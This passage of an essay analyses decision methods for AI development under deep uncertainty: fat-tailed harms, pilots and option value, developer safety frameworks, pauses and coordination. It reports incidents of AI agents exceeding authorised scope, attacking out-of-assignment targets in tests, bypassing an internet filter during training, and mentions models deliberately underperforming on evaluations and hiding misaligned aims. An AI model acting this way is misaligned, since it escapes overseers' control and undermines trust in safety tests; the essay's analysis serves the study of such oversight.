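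A simpler calculation for project A runs into the same difficulty. Suppose its benefit is certain to be 100 and its harm follows a Pareto distribution, a standard fat-tailed form. The harm is at least 5, and the chance that it exceeds any larger number x is 5/x, which statisticians describe as a tail with an exponent of 1. Half the time the harm is below 10, and it exceeds 1,000 only once in 200 cases. Yet the expected harm is infinite. If harm above some cap M is impossible, and the remaining probabilities rise slightly to make up the total, the expected harm is

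5 × ln(M/5) / (1 − 5/M)

| Cap on A's harm | A's expected harm | A's expected value | B's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 27 | 73 | 40 |
| 1 million | 61 | 39 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 96 | 4 | 40 |

The choice switches from A to B when the cap reaches about 814,000, and nobody could discover the cap from experience. The chance of a harm between a million and a billion is about 5 in a million, so the records of a thousand similar systems would almost certainly contain no example. But including such harms lowers A's expected value by about 35.

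Expected value is still much less sensitive to the bound than maximin. Raising the cap tenfold lowers A's expected value by about 11.5, but makes A's worst outcome about ten times worse. If B's harm also has a fat tail, with a minimum of 1 and the same exponent, the choice switches at a cap of about 2 million instead. If A's benefit also had such a tail, its expected value without caps would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

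*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009), a reply to Weitzman, accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus later explained that an infinite expected loss requires unlimited exposure as well as a fat tail. The example partly supports him. If the exponent were 2 instead of 1, A's expected harm would be 10 even without a cap, and A would be the clear choice.

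But the exponent is hard to estimate. Without a cap, A has the higher expected value if the exponent is above 1.09, and B does if it is below. Distinguishing an exponent of 1.05 from one of 1.10 with reasonable confidence would take nearly two thousand recorded harms, and a laboratory building a new kind of system has none.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, says he cares more about the basic idea than its mathematical form. He grants that warming may have a limit, but says the limit on the resulting loss would be an even larger number, such as the value of civilisation. He adds that several formulas can fit the damage from small temperature rises yet give enormously different estimates for large ones. This reply is persuasive for AI, because even though extinction may well set a finite limit on harm, that limit doesn't help much if people can't agree on it to within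 a factor of a thousand.

### Averaging uncertain probabilities

An analyst may know the size of a loss but be unsure of its probability. Suppose A's benefit is 100 and its only possible harm is a loss of 1,000. A is equally likely to be a safe type of project, with a 1% chance of the loss, or a dangerous type, with a 19% chance. Among 1,000 such projects, about 500 would be safe and cause about 5 losses, and about 500 would be dangerous and cause about 95. The overall chance of a loss is therefore 10%, the average of 1% and 19%. The expected loss of 100 equals the benefit, so A's expected value is zero and B is better.

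Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product. Here this method gives a probability of only 4.6%, which would make A worth about 54 and reverse the choice. But anyone who relied on this figure would expect 46 losses in a thousand projects, when the actual number would be 100.

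The difference mattered in a dispute about AI, where the same estimates gave about a 1.6% chance of catastrophe by the geometric mean and 9.7% by the ordinary average. The geometric mean is easier to defend for combining several people's forecasts of one event, because it stops a single high figure from dominating. But once the decision-maker has decided how likely each probability is to be correct, she should use the ordinary average to guide her bet. Defenders of the lower figure replied that the whole distribution matters more than any average. That is true if she can find out which type of project A is before building it, but if she has to choose now, the distribution makes no difference beyond its average.

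The same problem affects fault trees. Suppose a disaster requires two independent steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%. Multiplying the averages, which are 3.7% each, gives about 0.14%, roughly 14 times the 0.01% from multiplying the middle figures. An analyst who enters a typical figure at every step can therefore seriously underestimate the risk.

### Keeping a set of probabilities

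If the decision-maker doesn't know how likely A is to be the safe type, she can keep every probability the evidence allows instead of choosing one. Suppose she knows only that the chance of losing 1,000 is between 1% and 10%. A's expected value is then between 0 and 90, while B's is 40. A is better than B only if the chance is below 6%.

A cautious rule, Gamma-maximin, picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. (Gamma is the statisticians' name for the set of probabilities.) The rule picks B, because B's lowest expected value is 40 and the other option's is 0. Like maximin, it depends only on the unfavourable end of the range, so it would still pick B if the chance were between 0.001% and 10%.

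Another rule, maximality, rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. It permits both A and B. If waiting is worth zero, it rejects waiting, because B is better under every probability. It would also reject a version of A that cost 5 more and was no safer, even though the two versions' ranges of expected value overlap. Maximality doesn't require going beyond the evidence, but it leaves the main disagreement unresolved, since a developer and a regulator could both follow it and still choose differently.

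Lashkari suggests the cautious rule for Jones's problem. If the risk is somewhere between 0.5% and 2% and Jones's other assumptions hold, the cautious rule requires spending 23.2% of GDP, which is the best amount if the risk is 2%. Maximality permits anything from 8.3% to 23.2%. Both rules require spending at least 8.3% of GDP, so in this case the decision-maker can reject spending nothing without settling on a single probability.

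Troffaes and Gosling (2011), in *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, show that these rules are closely related to info-gap theory. They consider how many of 250 imported animals a customs service should test for disease. Testing more animals costs more, but missing an infection costs 10 million units. Nobody knows the probability that an animal is infected. If the service wants an expected cost of at most 3 million, the info-gap choice is to test 10 animals, which keeps the expected cost within that limit for any infection probability up to about 0.15%. Testing 10 is also the best choice in a Bayesian analysis with a similar average probability of infection. Maximality permits any number from 1 to 10.

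Troffaes and Gosling prove that info-gap and the cautious rule make the same choice at a given horizon h if the requirement equals the best guaranteed result at that horizon and that result gets worse as soon as h increases. If the second condition holds at every horizon up to h, maximality also permits the info-gap choices for the corresponding requirements. The proof covers nested sets of probabilities as well as nested sets of outcomes, so an analyst can ask how wrong a probability could be before a project fails. For example, if A's requirement is an expected value of 20, it can tolerate up to an 8% chance of losing 1,000.

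When the conditions fail, either rule can give the worse advice. Suppose one option costs nothing up to h = 1 and another costs nothing up to h = 2. At h = 1 the cautious rule treats them as equal, while info-gap picks the second. In another case, the costs of both options jump past the limit at the same h, so info-gap treats them as equal even though one is always cheaper. Troffaes and Gosling think any reasonable person would side with info-gap in the first case and the cautious rule in the second.

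Their result answers part of the criticism of info-gap theory. Under these conditions, a robust satisficer won't choose an option that is worse than another under every probability she considers. But she still has to decide which probabilities to consider, and the range from 1% to 10% needs as much justification as an error scale.

### Asking underwriters about imagined disasters

None of these methods can give a probability to a disaster that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to think of more disasters in advance. One team writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The teams then repeat the process to find disasters they had missed.

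The idea has a precedent in American terrorism insurance. In 2024 a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb in Atlanta that spread radioactive caesium, given the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. This shows that insurers can put a cost on an event that has never happened. But the programme did not ask them for the probability of the attack, and for AI the probability is harder to estimate than the losses.

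A story this detailed, such as a bomb at a particular corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, also has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the chance of the whole class of attacks that the story represents, without counting the same attack under several stories.

Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that, under reasonable assumptions about cost, their process gives better estimates than relying on past disasters alone. They recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, and think the process could reduce both exaggerated fears and complacency. They concede that it can't eliminate deep ambiguity. The simplest version of their model adds up losses from disasters that arrive at random, and in one example those losses follow a thin-tailed exponential distribution. If the average loss is 30, the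 chance of a loss above 1,000 is about 3 in a million billion under that distribution, compared with 1 in 200 under the Pareto distribution for A's harm. The underwriters would still have to choose between such distributions with hardly any data.

The process could still improve the comparison between A and B by putting a figure on hazards that the original estimates omit. Suppose the writers find 40 such hazards for A, each with a possible loss of 200, and 10 for B, each with a possible loss of 50. If the underwriters give every hazard a 0.5% chance, A's expected value falls by 40 and B's by 2.5, and B becomes the better choice. At 0.3% each, the reductions are 24 and 1.5, and A stays ahead. An underwriter would need a long record of similar cases to tell those two probabilities apart.

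## What changes when a project can be tested, delayed or stopped?

Most laboratories don't have to treat A, B and waiting as final choices, because they can learn more before committing themselves. A laboratory can build a small version, test it, and then go ahead, change the design or stop. Economists call the extra value of keeping such choices open "option value", which Arrow and Fisher described in the case of wilderness. It depends on irreversibility, because a laboratory that could undo any mistake without harm or expense would lose nothing by building first and learning afterwards.

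### A pilot before committing

Suppose a pilot costing 5 reveals the true values of A and B before the laboratory commits to either. If the estimates are right, the laboratory builds A and ends up with 65. If A turns out to be worth 10 and B 40, it builds B and ends up with 35.

Nobody knows what the pilot will show, but the laboratory can still calculate what this staged plan guarantees. At a given h, the worst case is that both projects have their lowest possible values at once. The laboratory would then build the better of the two, or neither if both were worth less than nothing, so the plan is worth at least

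max(70 − 100h, 40 − 20h, 0) − 5

The pilot reduces the final value by 5, so if the laboratory needs 20, at least one project has to be worth 25 or more. A is certain to be worth that much for h up to 0.45 and B for h up to 0.75, so the plan's robustness is 0.75.

| Plan | Nominal value | Robustness at Vc = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Build A now | 70 | 0.50 |
| Run the pilot, then choose | 65 | 0.75 |
| Build B now | 40 | 1.00 |

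A robust satisficer who needs 20 still builds B. She would not prefer this pilot at any requirement of zero or more, because when both projects disappoint, the laboratory ends up 5 worse off with the same project it could have built without the pilot.

The pilot is more attractive to a funder who sets a minimum robustness and then picks the highest nominal value. If she requires a robustness of at least 0.6, A fails, and the pilot has a nominal value of 65, compared with 40 for B. The pilot should also appeal to someone who mainly fears ruin, because the staged plan can't lose more than 5 however large the errors are, while A and B could each lose any amount. Waiting is just as safe if it is certain to be worth zero, but its nominal value is then also zero.

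A pilot can raise robustness if the two projects fail under different conditions. Suppose anything that lowers A's value by 100 raises B's by 20, and anything that lowers B's by 100 raises A's by 20. The better of the two is then never worth less than 45, so the staged plan yields at least 40 at every h. At a requirement of 20, the staged plan's robustness is unlimited, while A's is still 0.5 and B's is still 1.0. This is a reason to test projects that rely on different assumptions, because two versions of the same system are likely to fall short under the same conditions.

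### What the information is worth

Decision analysts usually estimate what a pilot is worth by calculating the expected value of perfect information. Barrett and Baum define this as the difference between the expected value of a decision made with perfect information and that of a decision made with what is already known. It is the most anyone should pay for research, because no study can provide more than perfect information.

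For example, suppose A is worth either 70 or −30, while B is worth 40 in both cases. Let q be the probability that A is worth −30. Without the pilot, A's expected value is 70 − 100q, so A is the better choice if q is below 30%. With the pilot, the laboratory builds A when it is worth 70 and B when it isn't, which has an expected value of 70 − 30q before the cost of the pilot. The information is therefore worth

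70q if q is below 30%, and 30(1 − q) if q is above it

At a cost of 5, the pilot is worth buying if q is anywhere between about 7% and 83%.

The calculation requires a probability that is unknown here, but a rough estimate is enough. If one analyst put q at 10% and another at 60%, they would disagree about whether to build A but agree to run the pilot.

It also needs the possible values, and −30 is an arbitrary figure if nobody knows how bad A could be. If the bad outcome were −1,000, the pilot would be worth running whenever the probability of that outcome was between about 0.5% and 83%. A larger possible loss therefore makes testing first easier to justify, even though it makes A harder to evaluate.

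An accurate pilot can solve the problem of fat tails. In the earlier example with a benefit of 100 and a Pareto distribution for harm, A's expected value depended on a cap that nobody could discover. Suppose a pilot lets the laboratory switch to B, worth 40, whenever A's harm would exceed 60. The staged plan then has an expected value of about 78 after paying for the pilot, whether the cap is a thousand or a billion, because the laboratory avoids every harm above 60 by switching to B.

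Barrett and Baum have also proposed measuring the value of research by cost-effectiveness, which avoids putting a price on human extinction. But an analyst would still need probabilities to estimate how much each measure would reduce risk.

### When a pilot doesn't help

These results assume that the pilot is accurate and does no harm, and that the laboratory acts on the pilot's findings. The table shows how robust the staged plan is when one of these assumptions fails.

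| Pilot | Robustness at Vc = 20 |
|---|---|
| Accurate and harmless, and the laboratory can stop | 0.75 |
| Can misjudge A's value by up to 10 | 0.45 |
| The same, but the laboratory allows for the error | 0.75 |
| Does a tenth of A's harm | 0.46 |
| Laboratory builds A whatever the pilot shows | 0.45 |

In the second row, the pilot measures B exactly but may be wrong about A by up to 10. A laboratory that builds whichever project looks better could then build A when it is worth 10 less than B. This plan is less robust than building A without a pilot, which has a robustness of 0.5. The laboratory can avoid this by building A only if it appears to beat B by more than 10. But to set that margin, it has to know the largest error the pilot could make. That leaves a smaller version of the original problem of unbounded errors, though it may not be much smaller, since METR's estimates for GPT-5.6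 Sol differed by a factor of at least 24 depending on how METR counted cheating.

In the fourth row, harm occurs during the pilot itself, so the staged plan also loses its guarantee against ruin. A tenth of a harm with no known limit still has no known limit. The Hugging Face breach happened during a test, and OpenAI traced it to its agents too late to stop it.

A test before public release may also come too late. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies approve internal use than about how they approve releases. If a system can do serious damage inside the company, it needs a pilot before the company starts using it internally.

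The last row describes a laboratory that could stop the project but wouldn't, perhaps because it has announced a launch date or promised investors a product. The pilot then does nothing except add 5 to the cost of A.

### A real-options model of general AI

Firms face a similar choice when they decide how long to keep developing a product before they sell it. Gries and Naudé (2022), in *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, apply real-options theory, which treats an irreversible investment as an option that the investor can use now or keep for later. In their model a firm spends a constant amount C each year on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). With interest at rate r, its total spending after T years is

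I = C(e^(rT) − 1)/r

At 5% interest, for example, twenty years of research costs about 34 times the yearly budget.

At every moment the firm can launch what it has, continue its research or give up. The profit it could earn by launching changes in sudden jumps, upwards after a breakthrough and downwards after a backlash, such as new regulation or a technical dead end. More jumps can follow the launch. Because a launch is irreversible, the firm shouldn't go ahead as soon as it expects to cover its costs. It should wait until the market value of launching reaches

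I × β/(β − 1)

where β is a number above 1 that depends on the jumps. If β is 2, the firm should wait until launching is worth twice what it has spent.

Option value doesn't always favour delay in this model. More frequent jumps can bring the launch forward or push it back. If breakthroughs outweigh backlashes by enough, larger or more frequent jumps lead to an earlier launch. Gries and Naudé note that the firm may then sell an imperfect and possibly unsafe prototype.

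They conclude that developing AGI would take too long and cost too much for most private firms, which leaves governments and a few very large companies. They see this as an advantage, because a small number of developers could more easily coordinate and avoid a race. But they reach the conclusion without putting actual costs into the model.

The model isn't enough for a laboratory to choose between A and B either. It assumes that the firm knows how often jumps occur and how their sizes are distributed. It also counts only the firm's profit, so harm to other people matters only if it leads to a backlash, and the launch time that is best for the firm could be too early for everyone else.

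### Safety frameworks as satisficing rules

Most large developers use a different method to decide. They publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities they will test for and what they will do if a system has them. These are satisficing rules, because the company proceeds if the system meets the stated requirements, even if another project would be better.

Ziosi and colleagues describe two main ways the frameworks work. Some companies will not release a system, or will stop developing it, if it crosses a capability threshold. Others set a series of thresholds that each trigger stronger safeguards, and these companies can still proceed.

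OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra followed the second pattern. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI called Astra its first model to be rated "Critical" for hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. Two days later, on 3 September, it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, and it planned to include paying ChatGPT users within days. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking capabilities. In the example's terms, OpenAI kept A for a few testers and gave the public something closer to B.

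The limited phase was also a short pilot. If it lasted five days, a serious failure that happens about once a month would have had only a 15% chance of showing up. Some relevant evidence was published later. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) describes results that Britain's AI Security Institute released on 28 September. With its hacking safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The released version has the safeguards switched on. OpenAI may have seen these results before the public did, but anyone outside the company had to judge the release without them.

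OpenAI treated the next model differently. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, says that OpenAI dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This resembles a tripwire, since the company held back a profitable model because it failed a requirement.

A satisficing rule depends on where the company sets the requirement, and AI developers set it less firmly than older industries do. American aviation regulators require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies set their own limits and often ask only whether a system adds risk compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that the baseline may be human performance, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. If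 the baseline is the previous model and each release may add 3 units of harm, ten releases can all pass and together add 30 units, as much as project A's whole estimated harm.

### How wrong could the tests be?

A company that applies a threshold directly to its test results makes no allowance for error in the tests. Suppose it applies the earlier harm limit of 42 to the estimates alone. A passes with an estimate of 30, although its robustness to that limit is only 0.2. If the company required harm to stay within 42 up to h = 0.3, A would fail because its estimate would have to be 24 or less. B could pass with an estimate as high as 39. The margin is 18 for A and 3 for B because A's harm is six times as uncertain. A single margin for every system would therefore be too small for unfamiliar systems or too large for familiar ones.

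The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to allow for later improvements in the system, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that users get around. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers' frameworks often leave out such margins, which makes the companies' decisions harder for outsiders to understand. They don't describe any developer that states how wrong its estimates would have to be to change its decision.

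OpenAI made a rougher allowance for error in August, using a worst-case rule that treats a threshold as crossed whenever the evidence leaves that possible. According to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), the company said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. The rule was workable because OpenAI responded by strengthening controls. If the rule had required abandoning the model, it would have ended nearly every project, since developers can rarely rule out much about a new system.

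OpenAI's next pause had a vague requirement for resuming training. In September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with testing and any use that involved tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) adds that training will resume once the company is confident it has additional safeguards. This is also a satisficing rule, but people outside OpenAI can't tell how confident the company must be.

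Many developers and researchers want companies to justify such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases work less well when the risks are numerous or poorly defined, and that they can't rule out unknown risks. A long, well-organised safety case could therefore make a company more confident without improving its estimates.

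### Rivals and the price of delay

A laboratory that stops to run a pilot may lose customers to a faster rival. If the delay lowers the benefit of each project by 5, the staged plan's robustness at a requirement of 20 falls from 0.75 to 0.5, no better than building A at once. If the delay lowers each benefit by 15, the plan's robustness falls to 0.3, and the laboratory would do better to build A without a pilot.

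These figures mean different things to the laboratory and to the public. If a rival sells an equally good system a year earlier, the laboratory loses revenue but its customers still get the benefit, so the delay harms the laboratory more than society. If the rival is careless, the delay harms society more, because the public bears harm that the laboratory may never have to count.

Anthropic also changed its rule for pausing because of its rivals. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) describes a revision of the company's safety policy that took effect in February. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

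There is a sensible argument for requiring a company to have a lead before it pauses. If a rival will soon build an equally dangerous system, a company that pauses loses a great deal and protects hardly anyone. But this condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest. Suppose two equally advanced laboratories would each get 50 if both paused and 20 if both continued. If only one continued, it would get 60 and the other would get nothing. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 20. A rule that requires a lead would not lead either laboratory to pause, because neither is ahead.

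Companies have since paused some of their work anyway. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says it halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). But the two companies committed only to letting outside evaluators work inside them, which doesn't slow anyone down but could help rivals check that a promised pause is real.

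Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and include too little planning for what to do if prevention fails. Companies, cloud providers and governments would then have to coordinate without knowing one another's plans. Even very reliable prevention fails eventually. If each of 100 releases independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%.

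Uncertainty about thresholds makes this harder. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate policy, in which a group loses heavily unless its members together contribute enough to avoid a tipping point. When members don't know where that point is, cooperation collapses because each expects the others to give too little. This happens even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate.

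Mengesha proposes a registry kept by a public authority. Independent experts would write scenarios, and laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans listing what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. For the two laboratories above, a filed promise to pause if the other does could make it safe for both to pause, provided each could check on the other. Mengesha admits that organisations might file plans they never intend to carry out, and that the scenarios might be too narrow. The bonds address the first problem. The second is harder to fix, because organisations can file plans only for the scenarios the experts have written.

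### Trying out methods for deep uncertainty

Mengesha also recommends RAND's Robust Decision Making, and points to a study that used it to assess British government support for nuclear power. An analyst could use the method to test a safety framework in thousands of simulated futures, varying the errors in the tests, the time it takes to notice an attack and how rivals respond. The analyst might find, for instance, that the framework fails mainly when detection takes more than a few days, and the company would then know what to improve.

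Ziosi and colleagues call the suitability of such methods for frontier AI "largely untested". They don't think cost–benefit analysis, the usual alternative, is any better, because it handles high uncertainty and hard-to-quantify harms poorly. They list the choice of method for weighing competing objectives as an unsolved problem.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes a small trial of a different approach, in which decision-makers have to show that they understand what they are deciding. Over twelve weeks, a team of four played the staff of an imaginary robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They began with Google DeepMind's published argument that its model couldn't scheme well enough to cause severe harm. But the argument relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get. It also concerned harms of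 perhaps a billion dollars or more, while the imaginary company could accept no more than $10 million in harm.

The team couldn't justify using the agent, so it considered instead whether to pay for more controls and evidence, and left deployment to a later review. It arrived at this staged choice without estimating any probabilities. It also limited its safety claim to three months and required new checks whenever the model changed, since a test of one version may provide little evidence about the next.

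The team worried that under its own solution, every review might end with a decision to gather more evidence. This could happen if tests of AI are fundamentally limited, for example because a model can deliberately underperform. The company would eventually have to decide while still uncertain. A pilot has option value only if some possible result would change the decision, so a company should say what that result would be before it funds another round.

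### Harms that nobody could have known about

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, objects to regulating AI through risk management, which assumes that people can identify outcomes in advance. She argues that generative AI keeps adapting and that people use it in social systems nobody fully understands, so some harms will be impossible to foresee and risk management can't prevent them. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She would write rules for particular uses and rely on redress and insurance to deal with the consequences, to avoid discouraging innovation.

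No list of hazards will be complete, but a laboratory doesn't need to foresee a harm to stop it. If it releases a system to a few users, watches what happens and can withdraw the system, it is protected against some surprises, as long as it notices them in time and the damage is still small. Regulators could require these precautions without knowing what the surprises will be.

Insurance works well for harms that money can repair. It doesn't help if the loss is larger than insurers can pay, or if nobody is left to make a claim. Insurers also need some idea of how likely a loss is to set a premium, so the missing numbers would be a problem for them too.

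### Deciding whether to halt

The largest proposed delay is a treaty to halt work leading toward superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose it, and their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence built with current techniques would destroy civilisation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* treats both signing and refusing as reversible. A country that signs could later withdraw and resume the work, and a country that refuses could sign later.

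Neither choice is fully reversible, though. A country that resumes work after ten years can't help people whom an earlier medical discovery would have saved, and it may not catch up with countries that never stopped. A country that refuses to stop can change its mind only while it controls its AI systems. The book claims that the first lethal failure would be final, and that a misaligned system would hide its aims until it could no longer be stopped.

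The case for signing a treaty immediately requires that superintelligence would be disastrous, that a treaty is the best way to prevent the disaster, and that governments must act now. The paper finds that the book argues far less fully for the last two claims. Whether governments must act now is a question about option value. People have a reason to wait for better evidence before signing if they expect clear warning signs while there is still time to act on them, but not if they accept the book's claim about concealment, because the evidence would then come too late.
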